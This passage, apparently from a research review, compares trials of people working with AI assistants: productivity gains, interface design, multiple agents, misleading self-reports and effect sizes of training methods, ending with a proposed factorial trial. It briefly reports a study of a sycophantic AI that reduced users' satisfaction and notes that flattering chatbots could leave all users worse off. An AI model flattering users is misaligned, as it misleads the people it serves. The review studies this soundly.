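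This ceiling may depend on the task. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in a model's computing power raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Among the consultants, analysts and managers, AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that required several steps with other software, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Participants had only a basic chat window with limited access to tools, which may have limited the gain on the multi-step tasks.

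*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) tests the interface itself by comparing a chatbot with a dashboard on four tasks. Participants felt that the chatbot took less effort, but it was clearly faster on only two tasks and more accurate on one. The sample was small, so the other results don't show that the two interfaces were equally good.

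The number of assistants can also matter. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people who practised maths with two AI agents, one acting as an expert and the other as a fellow student, did better than the other groups when they later worked alone. For essays, two agents with different roles preserved more variety of ideas than a single assistant. The loss of variety that Padmakumar and He measured may therefore depend partly on how the product presents its help.

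In all these trials, people's impressions are a poor substitute for results. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites a study of open-source developers who believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by 20%. Developers who rated their assistant on that impression would have rewarded it even though it slowed them down.

### How large is the effect of training?

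Some of these results can be compared on a common scale. The figures for Liang and colleagues are calculated from the averages and standard deviations they published.

| What differed | Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight instead of immediate feedback (Liang and colleagues) | Value of the purchase | +0.79 |
| Hindsight instead of immediate feedback (Liang and colleagues) | Rating straight after the chat | −0.05 |
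| Sycophantic instead of neutral AI (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 |
| AI help instead of none (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026) | Performance | +0.53 |
| AI help instead of none (Merali, 2025) | Expert grade | +0.34 |
| Person with AI instead of the better partner alone (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026) | Performance | −0.35 |

The largest difference comes from a change in training, but this doesn't mean that the form of feedback matters more than having AI help at all. A standard deviation depends on how much people's results vary in each study, and the shopping task made customers depend on the chatbot's honesty. Converting the similarity scores from the clarification trial and the percentage points from Riedl and Weidmann to standard deviations would require more information about their spread.

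For two groups of equal size, a difference of $d$ standard deviations accounts for $d^2/(d^2+4)$ of the total variation in the outcome. For $d = 0.79$, that is about 13%. So even in a task that favoured a large effect, most of the variation in what people got from their purchase came from other sources, including the products on offer, the participants' choices and chance. This percentage does not capture the effect of a fault that all models share. If every chatbot flattered its users equally, training would explain none of the differences between users' outcomes, though all the users might be worse off.

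Training affects how well people work with AI, sometimes strongly, but these trials show that it doesn't determine the outcome. People using the same model got very different results depending on the task and their own skill. The evidence that human feedback in particular determines how well people work with AI is weaker still, because neither trial that changed the training used people's ratings as the reward.

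### The missing trial

To measure these causes together, researchers could make three versions of one supervised model. One would be trained on ratings people give right after a reply, and another on ratings the same people give once they know how the work turned out. The third would have no feedback stage. Participants would use one version either to repair a program, which tests can check, or to write a grant application, which independent reviewers can judge. Half would work in a plain chat window, and half in an interface where they first enter their goal, audience and constraints.

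That makes 12 combinations. Beforehand, everyone would do one short task alone and another with an unrelated model, so that the researchers could separate skill at the work from skill with AI. Varying everything in one trial matters because the causes may overlap. For example, a model trained to ask for missing details could lose most of its advantage if the interface collects them at the start, and a skilled user might supply them without being asked.

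Such a trial would need far more people than most of those run so far. By the usual standards, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each. Testing whether the effect of training differs by that much between two interfaces takes about 3,200 in total. CollabLLM's user study could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation. The researchers would also have to follow up weeks later to see whether the program still worked and what the participants could do without help.
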